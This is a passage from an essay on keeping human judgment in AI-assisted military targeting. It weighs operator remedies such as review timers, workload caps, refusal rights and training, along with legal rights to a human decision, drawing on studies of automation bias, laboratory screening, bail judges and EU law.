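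Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Either process could limit weapons that select their own targets, but it would help the analyst only if the drafters also covered software whose recommendations people approve.

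### Changing how the operator works

An army can change the analyst's job without waiting for a treaty. Designers and researchers have proposed several remedies, but each could become a formality.

| Remedy | What it could give her | How she could comply without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Recording her own view before she sees the score | A conclusion that owes nothing to the score | Enter a guess |
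| A minimum review time | A chance to look properly | Wait for the timer |
| A limit on volume | That chance in every case of the shift | Click through the cases and finish early |
| A protected right to refuse | Freedom to act on a vague doubt | Never use it |
| Training without the machine | Knowledge of what to look for | Pass the course, then follow the score |

Having people record their own view before they see the machine's has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a manager who surveyed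 the staff might well remove them.

Recording a provisional answer before seeing the machine's may not improve accuracy. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, found that veterinary radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with an AI, whether it was right or wrong, though the study had only 19 participants. If the analyst rejected more good and bad recommendations in equal measure, her score on Youden's index would not change. She would have more agency because she would be defending a view of her own, but the people in the houses might be no better off. She would also need evidence on which to base that view, so asking for her opinion of a photograph thirty seconds before the software gives its own would not add much.

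**A minimum review time** gives people a chance to check a decision, but they may not use it. By his own figures, the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target apparently had time for more. A timer would have made him wait longer, but it would not have given him the raw records or a reason to open them.

**Limits on volume** have a long history in medicine. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked American laboratories were missing cervical cancers, Congress tightened the law. Technicians may now examine no more than 100 slides by hand in a day, spread over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also recheck at least a tenth of the slides a technician called normal.

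Later, laboratories adopted a machine that scans each slide and directs the technician to 22 places on it. Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues reported in 2010 that accuracy fell significantly when technicians using this machine went above 100 slides a day. The technicians' work resembles the analyst's more closely than most laboratory experiments do, because a machine chooses where a person looks and the person then judges. The comparison is limited because a slide can be kept for a second opinion, but the study is good evidence that a cap on workload protects accuracy.

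**A protected right to refuse** achieves little by itself, as Milgram's obedience experiments show. His participants knew they could stop and keep their payment, but about 26 out of 40 still went to the highest shock in the standard version. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 out of 40 did. The participants were obeying a person rather than a machine, but the result suggests that an army should let analysts see each other refuse. It should also make rejecting a machine's recommendation as easy as approving it.

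**Training** can help people both check a machine and work without it. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely.

Practice without the machine has to include the right skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they had mostly kept their hand-flying skills after years of automation, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, an analyst practising unaided should work out who lives in a house, not just operate the screen.

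Airport screening machines sometimes insert an image of a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. An army could similarly give its analysts practice and measure their performance by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, without sending aircraft to act on them. It would then know how many of the planted mistakes each analyst caught, without having to identify people killed in a strike. But it could plant only the kinds of mistake it had already thought of.

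The analyst would need most of these remedies at once, and together they would remove most of the speed that the army bought the software for.

### A right to a human decision

Another approach is to give rights to the person affected by the decision. European data protection law already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Institutions may be tempted to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on the machine's decision. Official guidance from 2018 therefore says that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

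The European Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to give someone a contract. The court looked past the lender's formal power to decide and asked what had determined the outcome. This law doesn't cover national security or defence, so the ruling doesn't apply to the house. Under the same reasoning, though, the decision would have been made when the software produced the 91.

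John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, gives reasons for such a right in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He thinks debates about AI judges focus too much on whether their rulings would be correct. In his view, people also have an interest in how a ruling is made, which includes getting an explanation, having somebody who answers for the ruling, and reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. He doesn't rule out that a machine could properly replace a judge.

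The American legal scholar Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of those affected in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and effects on third parties. He thinks none of them justifies it, and recommends a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. His list omits the interests of the official who decides, which is understandable because a defendant might reasonably object to a longer prison sentence for the sake of preserving a judge's agency.

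Human decisions can be worse than a machine's for the people they affect. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

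At least when they overruled the machine, most of these judges were exercising their own judgment rather than executing its decisions, and defendants or the public suffered for it. Anyone who defends the operator's agency has to accept this possibility, which might be a decisive objection in bail hearings. An institution could respond by finding out which of its judges belong to the 10 per cent and what they look at. It could also let the algorithm decide openly, under a named official, and give anyone who disputes the result a hearing before a judge who has not seen the score. At least in contested cases, that would meet much of Susienka's demand that somebody endorse the particular decision, and there might be few enough of these cases for the judge to consider each one.

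An appeal works for bail because the defendant is still there to make it. The man in the house can't appeal in time because he doesn't know that anyone has accused him, so a person has to judge his case before the strike.
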